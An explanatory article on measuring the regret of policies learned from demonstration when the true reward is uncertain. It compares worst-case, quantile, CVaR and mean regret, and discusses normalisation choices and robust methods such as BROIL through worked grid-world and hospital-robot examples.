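# Worst-case regret as a safety metric for learned policies when the true objective is uncertain

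## Policies, objectives and regret

Learning from demonstration means programming a machine by showing it a task instead of writing the task down. For example, a nurse might lift a patient out of bed a few times, and an algorithm would turn the recordings into a rule for moving a robot's arms. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a hospital robot of this kind to explain why someone should find out, before the robot touches a patient, how much worse the learned rule is than the best rule for what the demonstrator wanted. The evaluator has the recordings but not the nurse's objective, and many objectives, such as different weightings of speed, comfort and strain on the patient's back, would have led to much the same recordings.

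That shortfall is called regret. When the objective is uncertain, an evaluator can compute the regret under each plausible objective and report the largest value, the worst-case regret. A less strict alternative is quantile regret, the smallest value that the regret stays at or below with a chosen probability. Both require a precise definition of how well a policy performs under an objective.

### States, actions and returns

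The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R that attaches a number to each state. (Some authors attach rewards to actions or transitions as well.) "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A policy π gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, to take in each state. Its expected return, or value, is

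V(π, R) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where E averages over starting states, chance events in the environment and any randomness in the policy itself. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36% of an immediate one. An optimal policy for R is a policy with the highest V.

In learning from demonstration, the evaluator knows all of this except R. Most of the theory makes this strong assumption, even though the transition probabilities of a real setting, such as a hospital room, are not given.

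Reward functions are hard to write down even for people who are good at the task. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and the number of lane changes, and they admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for driving well. Their way round this is to describe each state by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, such as whether the car has just collided or is in the middle lane. They then assume that the reward is a weighted sum of those features, R(s) = w·φ(s). The evaluator knows the features but not the weights w. Since w stays the same at every step, it comes out of the expectation:

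V(π, R) = E[w·φ(s₀) + γ w·φ(s₁) + …] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the expected feature counts, the discounted average amount of each feature that the policy encounters. It does not depend on the reward, so an evaluator can compute it once and then get the policy's return under any weights with a single dot product. This is convenient when there are thousands of candidate rewards to check.

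Linearity is less restrictive than it seems, because the features can be any function of the state, and with one feature per state every reward function of this type is linear. The main risk is that φ omits something the nurse cares about, since no choice of w can then express it. Abbeel and Ng show that their performance guarantee then degrades in proportion to the largest error of the linear form, so the guarantee is useful only if that error is small.

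### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward function from behaviour. The first result in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the set, usually infinite, of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Some of the ambiguity is trivial. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists two cases: a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, and multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change how an optimal agent acts. Brown and Niekum fix the scale by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which also rules out the all-zero reward. This constraint does not resolve the ambiguity that matters for safety.

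*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses a small grid world to isolate that harder kind. Each cell is white or red, each colour has an unknown penalty, and the task ends at an exit in the bottom right corner. A single demonstration stays on white cells and leads to the exit, which suggests that red is worse than white and that the demonstrator wants to finish. But the demonstration never passes through the cells at the top right, where the shortest way to the exit crosses red. The best route from those cells depends on how much worse red is.

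In a simplified version, let γ = 0.9, and let the features be indicators for white and red cells, with weights −a and −b, where a + b = 1. Two routes lead from the demonstrator's starting point to the exit. The direct route crosses a white, a red and a white cell, and the detour crosses five white cells. The demonstrator takes the detour. The expected feature counts (white, red) are (1.81, 0.90) for the direct route and (4.10, 0) for the detour, so the detour is optimal whenever 4.10a ≤ 1.81a + 0.90b, that is, whenever b/a is at least about 2.5. The demonstration puts no upper limit on this ratio.

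Now start the robot somewhere else, where the direct route is again white, red, white but the way round takes nine white cells, with feature counts (6.13, 0). Going round pays only if red costs at least about 4.8 times as much as white. Here are two sets of weights that both fit the demonstration:

| Weights (white, red) | Return of shortcut | Return of way round | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
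| (−0.25, −0.75) | −1.13 | −1.53 | shortcut |
| (−0.10, −0.90) | −0.99 | −0.61 | way round |

Repeating the same demonstration does not help identify the reward function if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what unlimited data would leave undetermined. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, any reward function that makes the same actions optimal in the same states fits the data, however large or small the penalty for a wrong action. In states that the demonstrator never visits, the only restriction on the reward is that it must not make it attractive to leave the visited states by a new route.

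The situation is different, and I think less bleak than people often suppose, for a demonstrator who makes mistakes in a known way.

Skalse and colleagues also treat the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks better actions more often but not always, to a degree set by a rationality parameter β. How often the demonstrator makes a given mistake is evidence of how much return it loses. Unlimited data therefore determine the reward up to two kinds of change. The first moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, for some function Φ. Along a trajectory these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Neither change alters the difference between two policies' returns in that environment, so unlimited data from exactly this demonstrator,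 with β known, would determine every policy's regret there, even though the reward itself stays ambiguous.

Real evaluators are far from that limit. They have only a few demonstrations and no independent measurement of β. Skalse and colleagues also concede that people are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

Ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), this is why many earlier reward-learning papers could ignore the problem, and why it appeared when researchers used a learned reward in a new environment. Varied data helps resolve the ambiguity. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove for a class of randomising demonstrators that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently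 different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. In the terrain example, one demonstration from the second starting point would show whether the cost ratio is above or below 4.8.

Without such data, one can keep the whole set of rewards that fit or assign probabilities to them. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) argues for probabilities with a four-state example. In one state, the expert's action leads back to the same state with probability 0.4 and to two others with probability 0.3 each, so a high reward in any of the three would explain the choice. Their method starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and updates it with each observed action. The resulting posterior favours rewards under which the expert's actions look good.

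### Regret when the reward is known, and when it is not

For one known reward function, the regret of a policy π is the best achievable return minus the return of π:

Regret(π, R) = max V(π′, R) − V(π, R), with the maximum over all policies π′.

The regret of π under R is never negative, and it is zero exactly when π is optimal for R. Brown and Niekum call this quantity the expected value difference, and Ramachandran and Amir call it policy loss. With linear rewards, regret equals w·(μ(π_R) − μ(π)), where π_R is an optimal policy for R.

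In the terrain example, the shortcut has regret 0 under the first set of weights and 0.99 − 0.61 = 0.38 under the second. The way round has regret 0.40 under the first and 0 under the second. The shortcut's return is higher under the second set of weights, even though it is the right choice only under the first, so a return alone doesn't show what else was achievable.

Both terms in the definition of regret depend on the reward R. Changing R changes both the policy's return and the policy it is compared with, so an evaluator who does not know R can express regret only as a function of R, not as a single number. Across all the weights that fit the demonstration, the shortcut's regret ranges from 0 to 0.90, reaching 0.90 when white ground carries no penalty, and the regret of the way round ranges from 0 to about 0.57.

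Brown and Niekum's general problem is to find a high-confidence upper bound on a policy's regret under the demonstrator's true reward, given the policy, a set of demonstrations and the decision process without its reward function. The policy need not come from the demonstrations; an engineer may have tuned it by hand or trained it on another task.

### The other regret, in online learning

Regret also has another sense in reinforcement learning, where researchers use it to measure how much an online learner loses while it acts, observes rewards and updates its policy. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning* (2024) defines the instantaneous regret in round t as the optimal return minus the return of the policy used in that round, and the cumulative regret as the sum of the instantaneous regrets over T rounds.

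The regret of a fixed policy under a known reward is calculated in the same way as instantaneous regret. Cumulative regret sums this quantity over episodes, so it depends on how the policy changes during learning. A learner that loses 0.4 in each of its first 100 episodes and nothing afterwards has a cumulative regret of 40 after 10,000 episodes, although its final policy is optimal. A fixed policy with regret 0.4 accumulates 4,000 over the same period. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learning usually aims for cumulative regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per episode goes to zero. This aim makes sense because the learner keeps receiving rewards. A robot that has only demonstrations receives none, and running it for longer does not reveal the nurse's objective.

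The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses some of this vocabulary. It defines a policy's maximum regret over a class of possible models and calls the policy that minimises it minimax optimal. It then gives a minimax rate that grows with the square root of the number of steps, but that rate concerns the losses of a learner exploring an unknown environment and does not apply to a finished policy with an unknown objective.

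### Two lines of work

Bounds on performance under an unknown reward go back to Abbeel and Ng in 2004. The difference in return between a policy and the expert is w·(μ(π) − μ(expert)). If the two vectors of feature counts are within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε for every weight vector w whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1. The bound is therefore worst-case over these reward functions, but it compares the policy with the expert, not with the optimum.

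A worst-case guarantee on regret also takes many demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many are enough for their algorithm to come within ε of the expert. For two features, γ = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it gives about 28,000. Brown and Niekum use the reward posterior to bound a quantile of the regret against the optimal policy, and report needing several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier high-confidence bounds.

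The second line of work comes from decision analysis and deals with users who cannot state their preferences precisely. Regan and Boutilier applied minimax regret to this problem in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009). They choose the policy whose largest regret over a feasible set of rewards is smallest, and question the user to shrink the set. They assign no probabilities to the rewards in the set. The set can come from bounds that an expert supplies or from the user's answers, and they also allow for constraints from observed behaviour, as in IRL. When the constraints come from observed behaviour, evaluating a policy for such a user is the same problem as evaluating one for the nurse, who has only demonstrated a reward function.

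## Choosing the comparison, the scale and the summary

A regret of 0.38 may be serious or negligible, depending on which policy the evaluator used for comparison, what units the regret is in, and whether 0.38 is the largest value over the plausible reward functions, an average, or something in between. Papers differ on all three points.

The terrain example can show how much these choices matter. From the second starting point, the robot takes either the shortcut, with feature counts of 1.81 for white cells and 0.90 for red cells, or the way round, with 6.13 for white and 0 for red. The penalty is a for a white cell and 1 − a for a red cell, and the demonstration fits any a from 0 to about 0.28.

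### What to compare the policy with

Regret in the strict sense compares the policy with the optimal policy for each reward function. This is the most demanding comparison, since no policy can do better than the optimum. It also takes a lot of computation, because the evaluator has to solve a planning problem for every reward function.

Comparing the policy with the demonstrator, as Abbeel and Ng's bound does, takes less computation. The evaluator can estimate the demonstrator's feature counts by averaging over the recorded trajectories. The shortfall in return is then w·(μ(demonstrator) − μ(π)), which requires no planning. Brown and Niekum show that if the evaluator knows only that the absolute values of w's entries sum to 1, the largest possible shortfall is the largest absolute difference in any single feature count, because the worst reward function puts all its weight on that feature.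 This bound is never looser than the one Abbeel and Ng used, the Euclidean distance between the two feature-count vectors.

At the first starting point, the demonstrator's detour has a white feature count 2.29 higher than the direct route's and a red feature count 0.90 lower. The bound for a robot that takes the direct route is therefore 2.29, while the Euclidean distance is 2.46. But the reward function that attains 2.29 rewards every step on white ground, and someone with that objective would not have walked to the exit. If neither colour can have a positive reward, the direct route scores at most 0.90 less than the demonstrator's detour.

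A bigger problem is that demonstrators make mistakes. The two comparisons differ by exactly the demonstrator's own regret:

Regret(π, R) = [V(demonstrator, R) − V(π, R)] + Regret(demonstrator, R).

Suppose the demonstrator crosses eleven white cells from the second starting point when nine would be enough. With weights (−0.10, −0.90), the demonstrator's regret is 0.07. A robot that copies this route also has a regret of 0.07, but its shortfall against the demonstrator is 0. A robot that takes the nine-cell route has a regret of 0 and a shortfall of −0.07.

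Comparison with the optimum still works despite such mistakes because the demonstrations serve only as evidence about the reward, not as the standard to meet. Brown and Niekum point out that, for the same reason, it works with fragments of demonstrations, even isolated state-action pairs, which are not enough to compute feature counts. But if the method that infers the rewards assumes a nearly perfect demonstrator, it will treat the wandering as a preference, and the evaluator will compare the robot with the wrong optimum.

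A third possibility is a trusted baseline, such as the controller that the hospital already uses. The shortfall V(baseline, R) − V(π, R) can be negative, and if its maximum over all plausible rewards is at most 0, switching to the new policy cannot make things worse on average under any of them, which is often what a decision-maker wants to know. *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death* (2026) applies this idea to rules for treating patients, where the data give only bounds on the average outcome of treatment among patients who would survive with or without it. For each type of patient, the worst case is the upper bound if the new rule treats that type less often than the baseline does, and the lower bound otherwise.

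The comparison also affects which reward functions look dangerous. In their red-and-white grid world, Brown and colleagues optimised one policy for its return and another for its margin over the demonstrator, in both cases averaging over the worst 5% of the reward distribution. The policy optimised for return took a shortcut through a red cell, since white cells might be costly too. The policy optimised for the margin avoided red completely. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so under a reward function with a very high cost for red, any policy that crosses red does much worse than the demonstrator.

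Control theorists face a similar choice when the dynamics, rather than the reward, are uncertain. *Robust Regret Control with Uncertainty-Dependent Baseline* (2025) measures regret against a controller that has access to future disturbances. This baseline can be designed once, for the nominal system, or redesigned for each possible system. The paper concludes that the redesigned baseline better reflects the true performance gap. Regret against the optimal policy for each reward function follows the same logic, because the baseline changes with the reward function.

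### One average or one number per starting state

The value V averages over starting states, and so does regret. If d(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and V(π, R, s) is the return from s, then

Regret(π, R) = Σ d(s) [V(π_R, R, s) − V(π, R, s)],

where π_R is optimal for R from every state. Brown and Niekum see the average as an advantage over matching the recorded trajectories, because it covers every state where the robot might start, including those for which nobody gave a demonstration.

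Average regret can also hide a large loss from a single starting state. A policy that is optimal from 19 of 20 equally likely starting states but loses 0.38 from the last has an average regret of 0.019. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) therefore compute a quantile of the regret separately for each starting state. They focus on the state where this quantile is highest and request the next demonstration there.

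Averaging over starting states before taking the worst case over reward functions can give a different result from averaging afterwards, even when no start is rare. Suppose a policy has a regret of 1 from state A under one reward function, 1 from state B under another, and zero otherwise. If both starts are equally likely, its worst-case average regret is 0.5, but its worst-case regret from each state is 1. The average suits a vacuum cleaner, because its small losses in one room and gains in another fall to the same owner. The worst case for each state suits the hospital robot better, because a starting state may be a particular patient's position in bed, and good results with other patients do not compensate that patient.

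### Fixing the scale

Multiplying a reward function by 10 changes no decision but multiplies every regret by 10. If the set of plausible rewards contains all positive multiples of its members, the worst-case regret is infinite for any policy that is not optimal under every reward in the set. An evaluator therefore has to fix the scale of each reward before taking the maximum regret over the set.

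The simplest way to set the scale is to fix the length of the weight vector. Brown and Niekum's constraint fixes the L1 norm, the sum of the weights' absolute values. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) requires the squares to sum to 1 (the L2 norm). The choice of norm changes how large regrets are when the weight is spread over many features. A reward function with all its weight on one feature is the same under both norms, but one that spreads its weight evenly over 100 features has weights of 0.01 under L1 and 0.1 under L2, so its regrets are ten times as large under L2. Units matter too, because recording a distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its feature count by 100 without changing the limit on its weight.

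Fixing a norm does not even guarantee that equivalent rewards have equal regret. In a version of the terrain task that never ends, the weights (−0.45, −0.55) and (0, −1) both have an L1 norm of 1. Every cell is white or red, so the first reward function gives a constant −0.45 per step plus an extra −0.10 on red. The constant affects all policies equally, so both reward functions rank all policies in the same order, but every policy's regret is ten times as large under the second.

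*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), a paper on measuring the distance between reward functions, avoids this by removing whatever doesn't affect the ranking of policies, such as the constant here, before dividing by a norm. The choice of norm still had some effect. Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments, one of the paper's distances had a correlation with regret of 0.856 under the L2 norm and 0.873 under L1. For an older distance that removes less, replacing the L2 norm with versions of the maximum norm cut the correlation from 0.778 to 0.052.

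The alternative is to leave the weights alone and divide the regret by something that grows with them. Trinh and colleagues use the regret of a policy that picks actions uniformly at random:

nEVD(π, R) = [V(π_R, R) − V(π, R)] / [V(π_R, R) − V(random, R)].

Normalised regret divides a policy's regret by the regret of random behaviour. It is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for one that is no better than random. Multiplying all rewards by a positive factor does not change it, and neither does adding a constant reward per step in a never-ending task. A threshold of 0.3 lets the policy lose, relative to an optimal policy, up to 30% of what random behaviour would lose. Users can set such a threshold more easily than one in units of reward.

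Normalised regret becomes unstable when the random policy is nearly optimal. If the optimal return is 10 and the learned policy earns 9.9, regret is 0.1. Normalised regret is then 0.02 if the random policy earns 5, 2 if it earns 9.95, and 10 if it earns 9.99. If the 9.99 is an estimate that may be off by 0.005 in either direction, normalised regret could be anywhere from 6.7 to 20.

Sometimes a high ratio is informative. Suppose a task fails only if the robot picks the same wrong action, out of four, five times in a row. A random policy fails once in 1,024 attempts on average, so a policy that always fails has a normalised regret of 1,024. In other cases, the division removes the size of the difference between policies, which the evaluator needs. In the terrain example, if the random policy chooses each route with equal probability, its regret is half the difference between them. The wrong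 route then has a normalised regret of 2 under every reward function, however small the difference. The worst-case normalised regret is therefore 2 for both routes, while under the L1 norm it is 0.90 for the shortcut and 0.57 for the way round.

Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the best and worst policies' returns, which keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. To avoid dividing by zero when all policies are equally good, they multiply the other side of the inequality by this difference instead. An evaluator can do the same with normalised regret by checking whether Regret(π, R) ≤ 0.3 × Regret(random, R). This removes the undefined case, but the check is still sensitive when the right-hand side is small.

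*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimum value for the denominator of normalised regret. Its benchmark tests whether language models ask useful clarifying questions when a user's request is ambiguous. It measures each model's regret relative to a reference planner, then divides that regret by the planner's advantage over answering immediately, or by a small constant if the advantage is smaller. One model, K2Think V2, identified the right meaning 74% of the time but had a normalised regret of 8.75, because its long dialogues scored far worse than an immediate answer.

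Their results also show that normalising can change a ranking. GPT 4.1 had slightly lower regret than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.337 against 0.340) but higher normalised regret (0.582 against 0.563). The divisor differs between requests, so the two measures weight the same mistakes differently. Dividing regret by a quantity that varies with the reward function has the same effect.

Dividing by a return instead of a difference between returns is riskier. For cases where a baseline policy exists, Trinh and colleagues define the percent improvement over it as

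PIOB(π, baseline, R) = [V(π, R) − V(baseline, R)] / V(baseline, R).

Dividing the change in return by the baseline's return gives 20% when the baseline return is 10 and the new return is 12. In the terrain example, all returns are negative, so this formula gives the wrong sign. Suppose the shortcut is the baseline and the way round is the new policy. With weights (−0.10, −0.90), the return rises from −0.99 to −0.61, but the formula gives −38%. With weights (−0.25, −0.75), the return falls from −1.13 to −1.53, but the formula gives +36%. Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline's return corrects the sign, but the percentage still grows without limit as that return approaches zero. It also still depends on where the reward function's zero is set. For instance, adding 100 to both returns in the first example changes the 20% to 1.8%.

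In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Brown and colleagues propose dividing regret by the optimal return, which has the same weakness. The table shows two mistakes measured on each scale, with the coin toss as the random policy.

| Scale | Way round, weights in ratio 1 to 3 | Shortcut, weights in ratio 1 to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 norm of 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| L2 norm of 1 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Divided by random policy's regret | 2 | 2 |
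| Divided by range of returns | 1 | 1 |
| Divided by optimal return | −0.36 | −0.62 |

The negative values are dangerous in a worst-case calculation, because a maximum over reward functions would pass over both mistakes.

### From many regrets to one number

Once the comparison and the scale are fixed, the evaluator has one regret for each plausible reward function. The worst-case regret is the largest:

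max Regret(π, R), over all R in the feasible set.

Worst-case regret requires only a set of reward functions, not their probabilities, but it depends heavily on the limits of that set. For instance, the shortcut's worst-case regret drops from 0.90 to 0.43 if the evaluator can rule out that the penalty for red is more than ten times the penalty for white.

The other summaries require a probability distribution over reward functions, usually the posterior given the demonstrations. Quantile regret, or the α-value-at-risk (α-VaR) of regret, is

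VaR_α = the smallest z for which P(Regret(π, R) ≤ z) ≥ α.

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average regret over the worst 1 − α share of the distribution. For a continuous distribution this is the average of all regrets at or above VaR_α. For a finite sample, where many reward functions may have exactly the same regret, a safer definition is

CVaR_α = min over σ of { σ + E[max(0, Regret(π, R) − σ)] / (1 − α) }.

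Brown and colleagues summarise performance, where lower is worse, so they reverse this formula. Their value at risk is a low quantile, which they want to raise. Percent improvement also needs a low quantile, at level 1 − α.

Mean regret is E[Regret(π, R)] = E[V(π_R, R)] − E[V(π, R)]. The first term is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by mean regret gives the same order as ranking them by expected return over the posterior. This no longer holds when regret is normalised, because the divisor varies with R.

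If every white cost from 0 to 0.28 is equally likely, the two routes compare as follows, with α = 0.95 and the L1 norm:

| Summary | Needs probabilities | Shortcut | Way round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | no | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| CVaR | yes | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Quantile | yes | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Mean | yes | 0.27 | 0.11 |

Here the quantile and CVaR are close because the regrets are evenly spread near the top. They can be far apart. Suppose that, out of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, a policy has regret 0.1 under 960 and 5 under the other 40. The 0.95 quantile is 0.1, lower even than the mean of 0.30. CVaR averages the worst 50 and is 4.02. If the 40 large regrets were 50 instead of 5, the quantile would still be 0.1, and CVaR would rise to 40.02. (Averaging all regrets at or above the quantile would be wrong here. It would include the whole sample and just return the mean.)

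Mixing policies can also raise a quantile of regret while lowering the largest regret. Suppose policy A has regret 10 under 4% of the distribution and policy B has regret 10 under a different 4%, with regret 0 elsewhere. Both have a 0.95 quantile of 0. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has expected regret 5 under 8% of the distribution, so its 0.95 quantile is 5. CVaR at the same level falls from 8 for each policy to 5 for the mixture. This is one reason to prefer CVaR when regret under rare objectives could be catastrophic. Brown and colleagues also allow a weighted average of the mean and CVaR for tasks such as vacuuming, where excessive caution is a drawback.

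An evaluator who reports a 0.95 quantile of 0.3 claims that, with a probability of at least 95%, the policy's regret under the true reward function is no more than 0.3. That probability is only as reliable as the prior, the features and the model of the demonstrator's mistakes used to calculate it. The quantile does not limit the regret in the remaining 5%.

A low 95% quantile of regret also doesn't mean that 95% of runs will go well. The nurse has one objective, and if it lies in the bad 5%, the robot incurs the excess loss on average for as long as it runs the policy. A single run can also end badly even when the regret is 0, because returns are averaged over chance events in the environment. The level α is separate from the statistical confidence, 1 − δ, that the evaluator has not underestimated the quantile by using a finite sample of reward functions. Brown and Niekum usually want 1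 − δ to be high, whereas α should depend on how catastrophic a failure could be and how risk-averse the user is.

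## What regret shows that expected return does not

Suppose the hospital robot has only three policies. Policy A takes a short cut, policy B takes a detour, and policy C stays put. The demonstrations leave three reward functions possible, R1, R2 and R3, with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The returns are:

| Policy | R1 (0.90) | R2 (0.08) | R3 (0.02) | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
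| A (short cut) | 10 | 4 | −20 | 8.92 |
| B (detour) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7.00 |
| C (stay put) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

By expected return, A is clearly the best. To get the regrets, subtract each return from the highest one in its column, which is 10 under R1 and 7 under R2 and R3:

| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 | Mean | 0.95 quantile | 0.99 quantile | 0.95 CVaR | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
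| A | 0 | 3 | 27 | 0.78 | 3 | 27 | 12.6 | 27 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.70 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 7 | 9.70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A's worst-case regret is 27, nine times B's and far above C's 10. By this measure, the policy with the best expected return is worse than never moving.

Not every summary of the regrets shows this. The 0.95 quantile is 3 for both A and B, because A's regret is at most 3 under R1 and R2, which together have a probability of 0.98. The 0.99 quantile also covers R3, so it is 27 for A. CVaR already separates the two policies at the 0.95 level. A's worst 5% consists of the 2% with regret 27 and another 3% with regret 3, which average (0.02 × 27 + 0.03 × 3) / 0.05 = 12.6.

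### Why mean regret cannot change the ranking

Mean regret ranks the three policies in the same order as expected return, as it would for any set of policies, because the average optimal return is the same for every policy and cancels in any comparison. The gaps between policies are also the same, so A and B differ by 1.92 on both measures. The evaluator therefore has to look at the tail of the regrets or at their maximum to learn anything new about which policy is better.

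The size of the mean regret is still useful. Someone who knew the true reward function would choose A under R1 and B otherwise, for an average return of 9.70. Choosing A without that knowledge gives an average of 8.92, and the difference, 0.78, is the lowest mean regret in the table. For an evaluator who cares only about expected return, further demonstrations are therefore worth at most 0.78 on average.

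When rewards are linear in features, a policy's expected return is E[w]·μ(π), which depends on the reward posterior only through the average weights. A narrow posterior and a wide one with the same mean therefore give every policy the same expected return. An evaluator who looks only at this number can't tell whether the demonstrations determined the objective or left it highly uncertain.

A's expected return of 8.92 already includes the 2% chance of −20, so someone who fully trusts the probabilities and the scale of the rewards doesn't need to count that risk separately. But both depend on modelling choices, and the ranking of A and B can be sensitive to them. If probability moves from R1 to R3, B overtakes A once R3 reaches 8.4%, and a posterior based on a few demonstrations and a guessed β could well be off by that much. Multiplying R3 by 5 doesn't change which decisions it favours, but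 it also puts B ahead, with an expected return of 7.56 to A's 7.32.

Errors in the probabilities do not affect worst-case regret, but the scale of the rewards does. Rescaling R3 never puts A strictly ahead of B, but multiplying R1 by 10 does, because it raises B's regret under R1 to 30.

### Lowest return or largest regret

In the example above, an evaluator could have rejected A without calculating any regrets, just by looking at each policy's lowest return, which is −20 for A, 7 for B and 0 for C. Maximin return, the rule of choosing the policy whose lowest return is highest, also picks B. It takes less computation than minimax regret because it does not require an optimal policy for each reward function. But the two rules can disagree badly:

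| Policy | Return under R1 | Return under R2 | Lowest return | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 10 | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Maximin picks Y, giving up 90 under R1 to gain 1 under R2. Returns are low under R2 whatever the robot does, so maximin compares the policies only under R2, where the choice hardly affects the return. Minimax regret picks X because the policies' returns differ much more under R1.

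Regan and Boutilier trace minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it but did not endorse it. It appeals in planning because it protects against bad cases without the excessive caution of maximin. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, adopt it for this reason in problems where both the costs and the transition probabilities are uncertain. Brown and colleagues give an example of such excessive caution, in which a robot that learns from people avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring altogether because the patch could be lava.

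Maximin also depends on where each reward function has its zero. If every return under R2 rises by 20, X's lowest return becomes 20 and Y's becomes 10, so maximin switches to X. Regret does not change, because the optimal return also rises by 20. In a task that never ends, adding a constant reward per step has this effect, and the constant cannot be inferred from demonstrations. A maximin evaluator would have to choose it by convention, and that choice could change which policy ranks first.

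A different weakness of minimax regret is that a policy nobody would choose can affect the choice between two others. Adding a policy Z that returns −50 under R1 and 95 under R2 raises the best return under R2 to 95, so the largest regrets become 95 for X, 94 for Y and 150 for Z. Minimax regret now ranks Y above X, although neither has changed and Z is the worst of the three. Under maximin and expected return, a rejected option never affects the comparison between two others. An evaluator who uses regret therefore has to be careful about which policies count as available. For example, a planning program may find an optimal policy that includes movements no hospital would allow, and counting that policy would still raise the best return used to measure every other policy's regret.

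### Training for the average and the tail

If expected return leaves out the tail, one remedy is to put the tail into the training objective. Brown and colleagues did this in their 2020 paper with a method they named BROIL, for Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning. It chooses the policy that maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)],

where ψ is either the policy's return or its margin over the demonstrator, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Since higher ψ is better, CVaR here is the average over the lowest 1 − α share of the distribution. Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary maximisation of expected return, and λ = 0 considers only the tail.

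For the three policies above and α = 0.95, the lowest 5% of A's returns average −5.6. With ψ as the return, the formula selects A if λ is above about 0.87 and B if it is lower. If the evaluator instead minimises the same weighted average of mean and CVaR for regret against the optimum, the threshold is about 0.83.

Brown and colleagues chose CVaR over a quantile partly because it is easier to optimise. Maximising a quantile is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The CVaR version is a linear program, and they report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

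Their first test used only a prior over reward functions, with no demonstrations. At each of four stages of wear, a factory decides whether to replace parts of a machine or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost, but a long tail of high costs that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set α = 0.99. The policy for λ = 1 never replaced any parts, while the policy for λ = 0 always replaced them at the last stage and sometimes at the second and third. Intermediate values of λ gave up a little expected return for a large improvement in CVaR.

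Randomising, such as replacing parts only some of the time, can be a sensible hedge, even if it may look indecisive. Suppose the hospital robot chooses A at random one time in ten and B otherwise. Its worst-case regret is 2.7, compared with 3 if it always chooses B, and its expected return is 7.19 rather than 7.

The other test compared BROIL with two older methods in the grid world of red and white cells, where one demonstration leaves the penalty for red cells uncertain. Maximum entropy IRL matches the demonstrator's feature counts and ignores risk. LPAL, which uses linear programming, guards against the worst reward function by penalising the largest deviation from the demonstrated feature counts. LPAL's policy avoided red cells, but it was also optimised to match the demonstrator's count of white cells exactly, so it moved partly at random and did not always reach the exit quickly.

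BROIL beat the other two methods on both the average margin over the demonstrator and the CVaR of that margin. The comparison favours BROIL, though, because the scores come from the reward posterior that BROIL optimised against and the others never used.

BROIL also requires known transition probabilities and a finite list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) removes both requirements with PG-BROIL, a version that improves a policy in small steps. At each step, the algorithm runs the current policy and scores the same runs under every sampled reward function. It then adjusts the policy, giving extra weight to the 1 − α share of reward functions under which the policy scores worst. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, a reward function in this tail has a weight of 0.8 + 0.2/0.05 = 4.8, six times the weight of one outside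 it. Scoring takes more computation than usual, but the robot needs no additional runs.

One of their tasks shows how far the mean can be from the tail. A simulated robot moves towards a goal and may cross grey ground, which could be harmless grass or could hide mud and holes. The value of entering grey ground has this distribution:

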